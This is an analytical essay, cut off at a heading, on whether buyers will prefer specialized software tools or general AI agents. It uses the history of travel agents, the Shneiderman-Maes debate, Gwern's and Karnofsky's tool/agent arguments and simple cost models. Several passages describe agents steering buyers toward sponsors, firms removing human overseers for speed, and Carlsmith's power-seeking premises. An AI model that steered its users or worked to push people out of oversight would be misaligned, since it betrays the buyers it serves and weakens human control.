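# Will Markets Prefer Specialized Tools or General AI Agents? Evidence from Automated Travel, Brokerage and Other Services

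## What is being compared, and what each choice costs a buyer

An intermediary, such as a travel agent, stockbroker or estate agent, earns money by arranging deals between buyers and sellers. Many earn a commission on each sale, often paid by the seller, so the customer may never see a bill. When the internet began to let airlines and hotels sell directly to the public in the 1990s, many observers expected intermediaries to disappear, a change known as disintermediation. They reasoned that networks cut transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and making sure the deal goes through. Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield (1995), in *Intermediaries and Cybermediaries*, argued instead that networks would probably strengthen the traditional intermediaries. Travel agents did lose much of their work, but a good part of it went to online travel agencies such as Expedia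 and Booking.com, websites that sell the flights and rooms of many suppliers. This shift to new intermediaries is called reintermediation.

The new intermediaries replaced delegation, in which the buyer states a goal and someone else does the rest, with self-service, in which the buyer searches, chooses and completes the purchase. They did not provide an automated agent to do the travel agent's job. A traveller in 1990 could telephone an agent, name a destination and a budget, and wait for the tickets. Fifteen years later the same traveller compared fares and paid online, and was responsible for mistakes such as picking the wrong airport. Fortune (2016) called Expedia and Priceline "do-it-yourself booking sites" that had taken the place of living travel agents. Mark Lehto, an industrial engineer quoted in Purdue University's *Study* on the disappearance of travel agents, thought that help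 for travellers had become more automated and perhaps less helpful.

AI companies now sell general agents, which accept many kinds of task in ordinary language and carry out the steps themselves. Some people infer from what happened to travel agents that buyers will again prefer specialized tools that leave the decision to them. Others reply that buyers chose self-service only because delegation was expensive, and that AI makes it cheap.

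The robot travel agent is still missing, although the idea dates back to at least 1994. *Have data, will travel*, an article in *The Economist* that year, described software agents searching the network for cheap airline tickets. General Magic, a Californian company, was already building a system for such agents, called Telescript. According to Spellbound Productions' *Back to the Future*, an account by former General Magic staff, the company's 1995 share prospectus opened its case with Chris, a user who needed to travel to Boston on business. Chris gave a program his dates, card number and airline preferences. The program moved across the network to an airline's electronic office, booked the seat and left a second program there to watch for delays.

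The product failed, but its failure is weak evidence that travellers didn't want it. The handheld devices did not sell, other manufacturers did not adopt Telescript, and AT&T closed the network it ran on. IndustryWeek wrote at the time that the shopping service would work "eventually", as more merchants joined. With few merchants, the service would have been of little use even to people who wanted an agent to shop for them.

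### Calculating and executing

The best-known statement of the difference between a tool and an agent comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which he explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did not recommend donations to an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

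Karnofsky then described both kinds of software as two-step processes. The first step in both is to calculate from the data which action would do best on some measure. A tool then shows the user that action, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent executes it. He added that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps. IBM's Watson answered aloud when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky concluded that even very advanced AI could run in "tool mode" and would be much safer that way. Gwern disputes this conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that markets favor agents.

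A program that lists the ten cheapest flights to Boston and a program that buys one of them may run identical searches. The step after the search matters most to a shopper. With the first program, the shopper has to read the list and choose a flight, while the second program makes that choice itself. Whoever chose the flight made the mistake if it lands at midnight.

Some services fall between a tool and an agent. In the one that IndustryWeek described, the agent would look for the cheapest roses and the best theatre seats, report back, and place the order once the user pressed a button. The button is an approval step, a point where the agent must stop until the user agrees. An agent with enough approval steps is effectively a tool again, at least in how much of the user's time it takes. Karnofsky also allowed for small moves from tool toward agent. People could let a program skip particular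 steps of human review, such as the review of proposals to collect data, once experience had shown that those steps worked.

### Two questions that people often merge

The choice between specialized tools and general agents involves two separate choices. One is whether a product handles one kind of task or many, and the other is whether it takes the final action or leaves that to the user. All four combinations are on the market.

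| | The user chooses and acts (self-service) | The product chooses and acts (delegation) |
|---|---|---|
| **One kind of task** | Expedia's flight search | A robo-adviser, which invests a customer's savings and rebalances them |
| **Many kinds of task** | ChatGPT in plain conversation | ChatGPT in its agent mode, where it works a web browser to carry out a task |

A human travel agent, like a robo-adviser, is a narrow service to which customers delegate work. When customers moved to Expedia, they began doing the booking themselves, but the service still covered only travel. The shift is therefore evidence about delegation, and it bears on general AI agents mainly in that respect. It offers very little evidence on whether buyers prefer narrow products to general ones, because no general product was competing for the booking at the time.

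Buyers could easily choose delegation without generality, or the reverse. Suppose that in 2030 most people book trips through a program that handles only travel and does all of it without being asked. They would have chosen delegation but not generality. If people instead discuss their plans with a general-purpose chatbot and then make the bookings themselves, they would have chosen generality but not delegation.

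In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter first circulated in September 2025, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a similar distinction between horizontal agents, which work across many tasks and websites, and vertical agents, which specialize in one field such as tax filing, job search or travel. They expect vertical agents to perform better within their field and horizontal agents to be easier to reuse, since a horizontal agent can apply one memory of the user's preferences everywhere. Both kinds act for the user, so both belong in the right-hand column of the table.

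They add a question that the table leaves out, which is who supplies the agent. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the customer and goes from shop to shop. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the shop, as rented shoes come from the bowling alley. It fits the premises well, but it may steer the customer towards whatever the owner wants to sell, and it cannot easily leave with the customer. (One of the five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has an obvious stake in how that question turns out.)

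### Why arguments about AI risk depend on the answer

One premise of a well-known argument that AI could be catastrophic is a claim about demand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the version that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed. It has six premises: (1) powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals will become feasible; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building them with the right goals will be much harder than building attractive ones with the wrong goals; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control; and (6) this would be a catastrophe. The second premise, which Thorstad labels "Incentives", is the claim about demand.

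Thorstad, a critic of the argument, lists ways to resist the first, fifth and sixth premises, and he objects to the reasoning behind the third and fourth. The only premise he leaves out is Incentives, perhaps because he considers it obvious. But it is an empirical claim about what people will pay for. If customers turned out to be content with software that just calculates and displays information, developers would have less reason to build the systems that the rest of the argument is about.

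The research group AI Impacts has a wiki page on this point, titled *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* The page is marked as a stub and contains one sentence, to the effect that AI systems that seek to satisfy preferences will probably often be commercially desirable compared with tools. It gives no estimate, example or source. Katja Grace, who runs the project, last edited it in July 2024. The page above it in the wiki, *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, is also a stub.

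That matters because AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, whose primary author is also Grace, gives economic value as its first reason for expecting advanced AI to pursue goals at all. The paper specifies that the value must be of a kind that systems without goals could not supply, and its counterarguments include the possibility that the useful sort of goal-directedness is mild. A horse has aims of its own, but it would be worth less to its owner if it pursued one objective with total zeal. A program that books flights unasked would likewise be an agent in the sense that matters to a traveller, but far from the power-seeking system in Carlsmith's premises.

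### The price of doing it yourself and the price of handing it over

People rarely want an agent for its own sake. Shahidi and colleagues call the demand for agents derived demand: nobody enjoys watching a program compile prices for gas grills, and the buyer puts up with the process to get the grill. They expect people to use AI agents in two situations. In one, the buyer would choose badly alone, for lack of information or patience. In the other, the agent chooses about as well as the buyer would, or even somewhat worse, but saves a great deal of effort. (They mention one more reason for hiring a delegate, which is to conceal who is buying. It matters little for airline tickets.)

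Both situations fit into a simple comparison of costs. Self-service costs the buyer time, plus whatever the buyer's own mistakes cost. Delegation costs a fee, plus the time that it takes to brief the delegate and check the result, plus the expected loss from a bad choice, meaning the chance of an error multiplied by the damage that it does. In symbols:

- Self-service = *w* × *t* + *m*
- Delegation = *f* + *w* × *b* + *p* × *L*

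Here *w* is the value of an hour of the buyer's time, *t* is the hours self-service takes, and *m* is the average cost of the buyer's own mistakes, including overpaying. On the second line, *f* is the fee, *b* is the hours spent on briefing and checking, *p* is the chance that the delegate makes a mistake, and *L* is the loss when it does. A buyer who cares only about cost picks the option with the smaller total.

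Some of these terms, such as *b*, the briefing, are hard to observe. Shahidi and colleagues compare someone selling a house, who wants a high price and a quick sale, with someone buying one, who may care about the commute, the schools, the light, the age of the building and many other things that are tedious to list and easy to forget. They predict that agents will spread more readily where preferences are simple. Preferences are simpler for a routine flight than for a honeymoon.

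The expected loss is harder still, because a buyer may never discover it. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that after an agent has negotiated a purchase, the customer cannot see whether the offer was the best available or whether the agent had a reason to favour sponsored products. By contrast, a traveller who overpays by $40 on a website has at least seen the other fares. In their 2025 draft, Shahidi and colleagues add that buyers will want to know under what conditions an agent fails, and that somebody will have to decide who is responsible when it does. That decision affects *L*, because a provider that refunds botched bookings bears the loss instead of the customer, and can presumably charge for doing so.

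The value of *w* also depends on taste. In slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay about enjoying a trip to buy envelopes as a counterpoint to their own thesis. For someone who enjoys spending an evening comparing hotels in Lisbon, *w* may be close to zero or even negative, rather than $30 an hour. A dislike of letting others decide has much the same effect, since it makes delegation less attractive without changing its price.

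### A routine flight, with illustrative numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works. A traveller wants an ordinary return flight and values their time at $30 an hour. A given ticket costs the same however the traveller buys it.

Before the web, booking a flight alone means calling several airlines, noting down fares and collecting a ticket. Suppose that takes five hours of the traveller's time, worth $150, and that the traveller's mistakes cost another $10 on average. Using a travel agent takes half an hour of the traveller's time, worth $15, but the agent picks a flight that suits the traveller slightly less well, a loss worth $20. The airline pays the agent. After the web arrives, booking alone takes one hour.

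| | Time | Fee | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service before the web | $150 | $0 | $10 | **$160** |
| Travel agent before the web, paid by the airline | $15 | $0 | $20 | **$35** |
| Self-service after the web | $30 | $0 | $10 | **$40** |
| Travel agent after the web, paid by the airline | $15 | $0 | $20 | **$35** |
| Travel agent after the web, with a $30 customer fee | $15 | $30 | $20 | **$65** |

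Before the web, the traveller saves $125 by using the agent. Cheaper search alone reduces that saving to $5. A $30 fee alone would still leave the agent cheaper, at $65 against $160. With both changes, the traveller saves $25 by using the website instead.

In this example, an AI agent charges $2 and needs ten minutes of the traveller's attention, worth $5, so it costs $7 before any errors. Each error, such as a wrong date, a wrong airport or a nonrefundable fare, costs another $300. The agent's average total cost is therefore $7 plus $300 times its error rate, which is less than the $40 cost of self-service only if the agent gets fewer than 11% of trips wrong.

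That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. For a trip to a wedding, where a mistake might cost $1,000, the agent must err on fewer than 3.3% of trips. A traveller whose time is worth $60 an hour could tolerate errors on 19% of routine trips, because at that rate the website costs $70 and the agent costs $12 before errors.

Suppose the original traveller adds an approval step, spending ten more minutes, worth $5, to catch half of the errors before they do any damage. This step lowers the total cost only if the agent errs on more than 3.3% of trips. At an error rate of 10%, it cuts the total from $37 to $27, but at 1% it raises the total from $10 to $13.50. Buyers therefore have a reason to drop the approval step as agents become more reliable.

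Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first where stakes are high, options are many and hard to judge, and the buyer has little practice, as with a house that a family buys once in a decade. By that standard, a routine flight is not the most promising use for an AI agent. For a purchase like a house, *t* and *m* are both large, so self-service is already burdensome, but *L* and the briefing are large too. They concede that while the reasons for wanting an agent are clear, how much people will pay for one is much less clear.

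### Why market share does not reveal taste

Economists often infer preferences from behaviour, since what people pay for can be a better guide than what they say in a survey. This method, called revealed preference, needs some care here because people with the same attitudes can still make different choices. Suppose travellers all have the same attitude to travel agents and to websites, face the costs of the routine flight above, and differ only in the value of their time. The next table gives the hourly value of time below which self-service is the cheaper choice.

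| | The airline pays the travel agent | The customer pays a $30 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Before the web (five hours of search) | $2.22 | $8.89 |
| After the web (one hour of search) | $20 | $80 |

In the top left corner, practically everyone uses a travel agent. In the bottom right, everyone whose time is worth less than $80 an hour books without one. Tastes are the same in both corners, though an observer who saw only market shares would conclude that people had come to like travel agents less. The web by itself is enough to make a traveller whose time is worth $15 an hour stop using an agent, and the fee by itself is enough for one whose time is worth $5. Most of the shift happens when the two are combined, so it is hard to attribute the result to either one.

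Market share also doesn't measure demand for options that nobody offered. In *On AI agents*, Karpf asks what revenue model could sustain personal "digital butlers" when websites made money by keeping people on the site to see targeted advertising. A butler that did the browsing would have kept people away from the ads. If that is right, self-service was common on the web of the 2000s partly because it made more money for site owners, and a traveller's choice of Expedia over Priceline doesn't show whether they would have preferred a delegate, which neither company sold.

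Shahidi and colleagues expect that many uses of AI agents will be jobs people would otherwise never have attempted, such as getting twenty quotes for a small repair or checking a fare every hour for a month. The alternative to delegating those jobs is leaving them undone, so past shares of bookings or trades don't measure demand for them.

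## The case that buyers will prefer specialized tools

Market share is weak evidence of what buyers prefer, so anyone who predicts that people will keep using tools has to explain why they would do the work themselves when they could pay for an agent to do it. Four arguments recur. People often learn what they want only by looking at the options. A good interface lets them check a choice in seconds. When the user takes the final action, there is little doubt about who was responsible. And a product built for one task is much easier to test and regulate than one that will attempt anything. The first three arguments favour self-service over delegation, while the last favours narrow products over general ones.

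### Shneiderman's case for control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made most of this case before capable agents were on the market. In 1997 he twice debated Pattie Maes, who ran the software agents group at the MIT Media Laboratory and had co-founded Firefly, one of the first companies to sell such agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents both sides in excerpts. "Direct manipulation" is Shneiderman's term for interfaces in which users point at things on the screen, see the effect at once and can reverse it.

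His FilmFinder program showed 1,500 films as dots on one screen, with the year of release along the bottom and popularity up the side. Users dragged sliders to filter by length or category, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. Users could start without a title or even a clear idea of what they wanted to watch.

A second example came from Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice. Shneiderman's group plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many more cases than the department expected took much longer. The researchers also saw odd lines in the plot and took them for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on the same narcotics charge, after drug busts.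 Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. A current AI system could probably find that cluster if someone told it to look for anomalies. But the researchers were not looking for anomalies, and an agent assigned to study late decisions would have had little reason to mention the cluster.

Shopping can work the same way. A couple who ask for a quiet hotel in the centre of Lisbon may discover from the photographs that they would rather have a balcony over a noisy square. In the cost comparison above, this problem falls under *b*, the hours spent on briefing and checking, because buyers cannot brief an agent on a preference they have not yet formed. Shneiderman passed on a similar complaint from an AI researcher about thirty years of work on automated planning. Designers would deliver a system, and users would immediately ask to change its parameters,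 which the designers had left out of the interface.

To help users check results, Shneiderman advised giving them an overview first, then letting them zoom in, filter and open the details. He thought a screen could hold 4,000 items in good order instead of the 40 icons of his day. He said speech was worse for this because it is slow and because speaking a command uses short-term memory that people also need for solving problems, whereas they can point and think at the same time. A traveller can see from a page of fares that a $420 ticket is not the cheapest, but has nothing to compare it with after hearing only that one recommendation.

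Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue of the debate and illustrated it with his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. When a colleague used it to photograph the debate, it focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were useless. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving poor instructions, the colleague for pressing the button, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning. With a manual lens, only the colleague would have been to blame. Shneiderman also pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who can't predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it might have helped.

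The press release for CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, summarized his side more bluntly: "what most people want is control and a sense of accomplishment". The sense of accomplishment is separate from the four arguments. Someone who enjoys having found the flight themselves gets less from an agent, however well it works.

### Maes's reply

Maes answered that people don't want to do some jobs, however good the interface. She would not repair her own engine even if the car came with a perfect interface for it. She accepted that she would never learn about cars and that she gave up control over how the mechanic did the work. In return she saved a lot of time, which she could spend learning about something else.

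In her group's Kasbah system, for example, a student with a U2 album to sell would tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out until near the end of two months before cutting the price. The agent would then haggle with other people's agents. Maes's group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial for the 15,000 people at MIT. Selling an album suits delegation well because the seller can state the whole preference in four short instructions and could lose at most a few dollars.

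Maes deliberately chose such cases, where errors did little harm, because she told the audience it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. She also thought Shneiderman's examples, with trained users and tidy databases, made visualization look better than it would on the web, which was too large and disordered to plot on a screen.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less by the end than at the start. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": adaptive software could run below the surface, as it does in a car engine, provided that the controls stayed predictable. Neither offered evidence about whether people would choose agents or direct manipulation if both worked, and Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks. His commercial evidence was that Q&A, Intellect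 and Lotus HAL, programs that took requests in ordinary English, had disappeared from the market, and that Microsoft's chatty Bob had failed. ChatGPT's success has since weakened that evidence, because it also takes requests in ordinary English.

### Testing one task at a time

Shneiderman's method also implies the argument about testing, although he didn't present it as an argument. He wanted designers to specify the users and their tasks, because only then could anyone measure how long people took to learn a task, how fast they did it, how many errors they made and what they remembered later. A developer can list the tasks for a program that books flights, but the list for a product that accepts any request would be endless. A buyer can't infer much from such a product's good score on flights about how it will handle a pension transfer. Regulators have the same difficulty, since they commonly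 approve a product for a stated use.

This argument is not a reason to keep the user in control, because a program that only rebalances savings is easy to test and still acts on its own. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for building "Tool AI" instead of superintelligence, defines such tools by their support for human decisions and by guaranteed control, but its examples include "competent but narrow and controllable agents".

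### The self-service economy

The historical evidence for this view comes mainly from the British sociologist Jonathan Gershuny. In the 1970s the usual forecast, which Daniel Bell made famous, was that people would buy more services as they grew richer. In *The Self-Service Economy*, a chapter of his book *After Industrial Society?*, Gershuny (1978) disputed that forecast because households were buying machines and doing the work themselves. They wore more clean clothes without buying more laundry services, and travelled more without taking more trips by bus or train.

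Using time diaries, Gershuny later found in *What do we do in Post-industrial Society* (2005) that the average British adult spent 25 minutes a day on unpaid shopping and related travel in 1961, and 52 minutes in 2001. Meanwhile, paid work in shops and out-of-home leisure fell from 27 minutes per adult per day to 18. He attributed the change to the self-service supermarket, which cut the retailer's costs by shifting work to customers, who drove further, walked the aisles and queued to pay.

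The economist Carl Benedikt Frey has applied the same idea to AI. In *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, Frey (2026) argues that AI is moving work "from worker to consumer", as the washing machine did when it replaced the laundress and left her former customers to do the washing. Travel agents and bank tellers lost work in the same way. Frey gives the example of a rat in his garden. He would once have called an exterminator, but this time he baited a trap as ChatGPT suggested, though the rat ignored it. According to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* column by Frey, he would replace the question of whether a machine can do a job with whether the customer can do without it.

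Frey also explains why people might choose self-service even when paying for help would leave them better off. They notice the accountant's fee they saved but overlook the evening they spent, which is called opportunity cost neglect. In the terms used earlier, they count *f* in full and discount *w* × *t*. A $30 booking fee could then put off a traveller who would spend $50 worth of time booking the trip alone. If buyers think this way, an agent with a visible price is at a disadvantage against a free website.

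However, this record is weaker evidence of what buyers prefer than it looks. Gershuny's supermarkets spread because they were cheaper to run, and we can't tell from his figures how many shoppers would have paid for an assistant to fetch the goods. The washing machine is even weaker evidence, because the households that bought one were delegating as much as the technology allowed. It took over the scrubbing, which was the worst part of the job, but no machine on sale could do the sorting, loading or ironing.

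Buera and Kaboski, in *The Rise of the Service Economy*, attribute the growth of services to rising demand for work that takes specialized skill, which makes home production less important relative to the market. For example, people wash their own shirts but pay a surgeon to operate on them. Frey would reply that AI now brings medicine and law within reach of amateurs, and he cites a family that used Anthropic's Claude to cut a hospital bill from $195,000 to under $33,000. He admits that amateurs get less expertise this way, because a professional notices things that a customer would never think to ask about.

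His best examples involve ChatGPT and Claude, which are general products. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of Americans' browsing records, found that people use ChatGPT at home mostly alongside productive online activities. This evidence supports a forecast of self-service with a general assistant, the lower left corner of the table in the previous section. It doesn't support a forecast that buyers will prefer specialized software, whose makers may lose customers to the same chatbot that displaces the exterminator.

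### Specialized parts behind a general front

Two further arguments start from how developers build AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to a single all-purpose mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues for thinking of advanced AI as systems that provide services by performing tasks, rather than as a rational agent with goals of its own. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that one service might supply a model of the world, another might plan and a third might make the decision. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very capable, and some can develop and train others. Drexler describes agents as "a class of service-providing products", as quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*. In his account,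 people can order an agent, but progress in AI doesn't depend on agents.

The usual complaint about Drexler's report is that AI developed in a different direction. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still endorses much of the report but faults it for neglecting foundation models, the large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. The report led readers to expect a separate model, trained from scratch, for each task in the economy. Instead, a handful of general models took on translation, programming, tutoring and much else.

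Some engineers still expect specialization to return because it would cost less. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes an "orchestrator" that interprets a request, splits it up and sends each part to a specialized expert, and claims that this would cut the energy used per task by orders of magnitude compared with running a frontier model for everything. But the customer of such a system states a goal in ordinary language and waits for the result. To the customer it is a general agent, and they have little reason to care how many models it uses.

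In response to Gwern's essay on tools and agents, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the two compete less than Gwern supposes, because they specialize. Training a model to predict a fixed body of data can use enormous amounts of computing power, whereas a model that must act and wait for a reward learns far more slowly. Most of the intelligence therefore comes from a large static predictor, which Barak calls an "intelligence forklift". He says that in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computation, and a thin layer on top would turn it into an agent.

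Barak's percentage dates from the GPT-4 period, and developers have since put much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which models learn by acting. Even if the figure still held, it would describe how companies make the product, and buyers pay for what the product does. Barak also says that agents are useful, that people will build them and that humans need not always be in the loop, so he at most partly supports the view that buyers will stay with tools. If turning a predictor into an agent takes little extra training, any company with a good predictor can sell an agent as soon as customers want one.

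### Delegation on sale before 2020

Companies tried to sell software that could act for its users long before they had language models. General Magic's Telescript, the system in which a program would arrange Chris's trip to Boston, reached very few people. According to the documentary *General Magic* (2018), the first device, Sony's Magic Link, sold about 3,000 units, many of them to friends and relatives of the staff. With so few users, hardly anyone could have delegated a purchase and been disappointed by the result.

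BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting put on the web in 1995, did work. A user typed in the name of an album, and the program looked up its price at several online music shops. *Multi-agent systems and decentralized artificial superintelligence* (2017) classes it as a shopping agent, but by this report's definitions it was a specialized tool, because the user still chose the shop and paid. Maes and two colleagues reported in *Agents That Buy and Sell* (1999) that a third of the shops blocked its requests because they didn't want to compete on price alone. Andersen built it as an experiment and never made it a business, and there seems to be no reliable count of its users. Price comparison did very well later, on websites that shops had agreed to supply. Sellers' consent mattered again in 2025 for Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying inside ChatGPT.

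Facebook's M came much closer to the human travel agent. From August 2015, selected users of the Messenger app could ask it to book a restaurant, order a present or arrange a trip. Software handled what it could, and human contractors did the rest. M was free, and Facebook hoped the software would learn from the contractors and take over. Facebook never expanded M beyond several thousand people in California and closed it in January 2018. *Wired* reported one insider's estimate that software never handled more than 30% of the work. M could do the job for its users, but Facebook couldn't afford to offer it to a billion people.

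Few Alexa owners appear to have shopped by voice, even though Amazon owned the shop, had customers' cards and addresses, and had sold tens of millions of devices. According to figures obtained in August 2018 by the technology news site *The Information*, only about 2% of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice that year, and about 90% of those had not done so again. With some 50 million users, that would leave roughly 100,000 repeat buyers. Amazon disputed the numbers and kept the feature.

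### Whether those failures count against agents

One objection is that most of these products couldn't do the job, so their failure is weak evidence about demand for one that can. This is true of Telescript. M's failure is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Its human contractors made it competent, and it failed because their wages cost too much. M isn't proof of strong demand either, because it was free to use. BargainFinder met resistance from shops, but it left the final decision to its users, so it isn't evidence about whether people will give that decision up.

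The evidence from Alexa is harder to explain away. In 2018 it could easily reorder batteries, yet people who were happy to own the device still bought their batteries on a screen. Misheard words may account for some of this, but the result also fits Shneiderman's remarks on speech, since a buyer who hears one brand offered at one price can't look around. *Agents and Agency*, by a blogger who remembers General Magic's promises, raises a further suspicion about steering. Hotels.com already sorts its results by default in the order that earns it the most, and a voice that reads out a few choices would make it easier to steer customers, who can at least change the order on the website.

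### What competence would change

Even if an agent carries out every request exactly as stated, buyers still have a reason to browse with specialized tools when they form their preferences as they search, as with a holiday, a sofa or a house. That reason doesn't apply when someone books the same flight to Boston for the tenth time. It also applies only to browsing. Once a buyer has picked a sofa, an agent could just as well negotiate the price and arrange the delivery.

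A buyer has no need to check a flawless agent for mistakes but may still want to check its loyalty, because it can favour a sponsor whenever two flights fit the request equally well. A buyer who doubts whose interests the agent serves therefore has good reason to want the list of fares.

Responsibility for an agent's errors matters less as the errors disappear, and a promise of refunds can settle many of those that remain. Maes held that people should be responsible for the agents they use, as for any other software they run. But money can't settle every case. A patient who must consent to an operation, or a couple choosing a school, may want to make the decision themselves even if they are sure the agent would choose well.

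Testing is still necessary because buyers need evidence that an agent is competent, and competence is easier to establish for one task than for a thousand. A specialized travel agent program with a published error rate would therefore have an advantage over a general agent without one, at least until the general agent has built up its own record on flights. That advantage would not extend to a website that leaves the traveller to do the booking.

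## The case that buyers will prefer general agents

The best-known argument that people will prefer agents comes from an essay that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, first published in 2016 in reply to Karnofsky. The essay contains an economic argument about what people want and a technical one about how AI systems learn. The economic argument starts from the claim that people want outcomes and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route wants to get to the destination, preferably without driving, and a trader who asks for a stock tip wants the profit.

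If that is right, the reading and choosing that a specialized tool leaves to its user is wasted effort. That is plausible for a tenth flight to Boston, a disputed parking fine or a change of electricity supplier, but too strong for the couple who learned from photographs what they wanted in a Lisbon hotel. Gwern supports the claim with examples but gives no sales figures. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that AI companies build agents because users want them, but its evidence is mostly announcements by those companies.

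One of Gwern's examples is an agent that consumers hardly noticed. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted a system that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation, and a lead developer called this the largest single improvement YouTube had launched in two years. Viewers still used YouTube as a self-service site and picked their own videos, but the company had delegated the choice of what to show them to an agent. Counting self-service websites therefore misses some of the demand for agents, because the owners of those sites use them.

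### What a person in the loop costs

The economic argument gets much of its force from Amdahl's law, which dates from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to office work. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a job cannot go any faster, and that everything else becomes *s* times faster. Then:

- Speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/*f*. If a quarter of the job stays as slow as before, the whole job can become at most four times faster.

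Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the time that a decision takes, better software can at most double the speed. The incentive to remove the overseer also grows as the software improves. Suppose a program needs one minute to reach a decision and a person needs another minute to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the program becomes ten times faster, each decision takes 66 seconds with the person and 6 without, so removing the person makes the process eleven times faster. A firm might accept a program that makes worse decisions in return for a gain of that size.

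People can also add errors. Gwern recounts that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. At that stage, requiring a person's approval takes time and makes the result worse.

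Most of an hour on a booking site goes on the traveller's own reading and deciding, so faster software would save very little. Any large saving has to come from taking over that work, which favours agents. But travellers have less to gain from this than trading firms, which lose money to their rivals if they keep a slow human in the loop. A traveller would save at most an hour, a few times a year, and rarely loses out to others who book faster. Concert tickets and cheap flats, which can sell within minutes, are exceptions.

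Amdahl's law also limits agents, because someone still has to brief and check them. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of small decisions, some of which are "novel", meaning not covered by the agent's existing knowledge. A person has to specify, check and correct these. In the model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. A two-week tour with twice as many novel decisions as a one-week tour would take twice as much of the traveller's attention. A one-sentence request would be enough for a tour of any length only if none of the decisions were novel.

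### An agent that can decline to act

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can do at least as well as the tool and can do better when acting would help. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting and look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. Shahidi and colleagues treat learning when to act and when to defer as a central problem that agent designers still have to solve.

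Even an agent that meets both conditions may be a worse purchase than a tool, because the proof compares abilities and leaves out the drawbacks of trusting someone with them. A cleaner who has a key to the house can do everything that a cleaner without one can do, and doesn't have to use the key, but some homeowners still prefer to open the door themselves. Likewise, an agent with access to a bank account exposes its owner to theft, manipulation and error even when it should only be giving advice, and the owner has to find out who will pay for any loss.

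Checking an AI's work also takes time. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker decides whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to check the result, and has to redo the task after catching an error. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, an AI gets it wrong 20% of the time, and a 15-minute check catches 80% of the errors (the numbers are invented). Delegation then takes 15 minutes of checking plus an average of about 10 minutes of redoing, and 4% of the results are still wrong. If the check takes 50 minutes, delegation saves almost no time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that for tasks with serious consequences, monitoring an AI closely enough could cost so much that a human delegate would be cheaper.

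These costs might not keep people from using agents, because people can skip the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes the early success of chatbots and image generators partly to how easily users can judge the output. In its model, the cost of automation falls and the cost of verification rises as agents take on longer tasks. It predicts that economic pressure will lead people to deploy agents without verifying their work. Gwern also expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools. He concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

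The proof is more convincing about what companies will sell than about how customers will use it. A company has little reason to sell only a tool, since one product can work as both a tool and an agent. A customer might then pay for an agent and use it for years only to compare fares, so subscriptions to agents would overstate how much people delegate.

### Why the agent would be general

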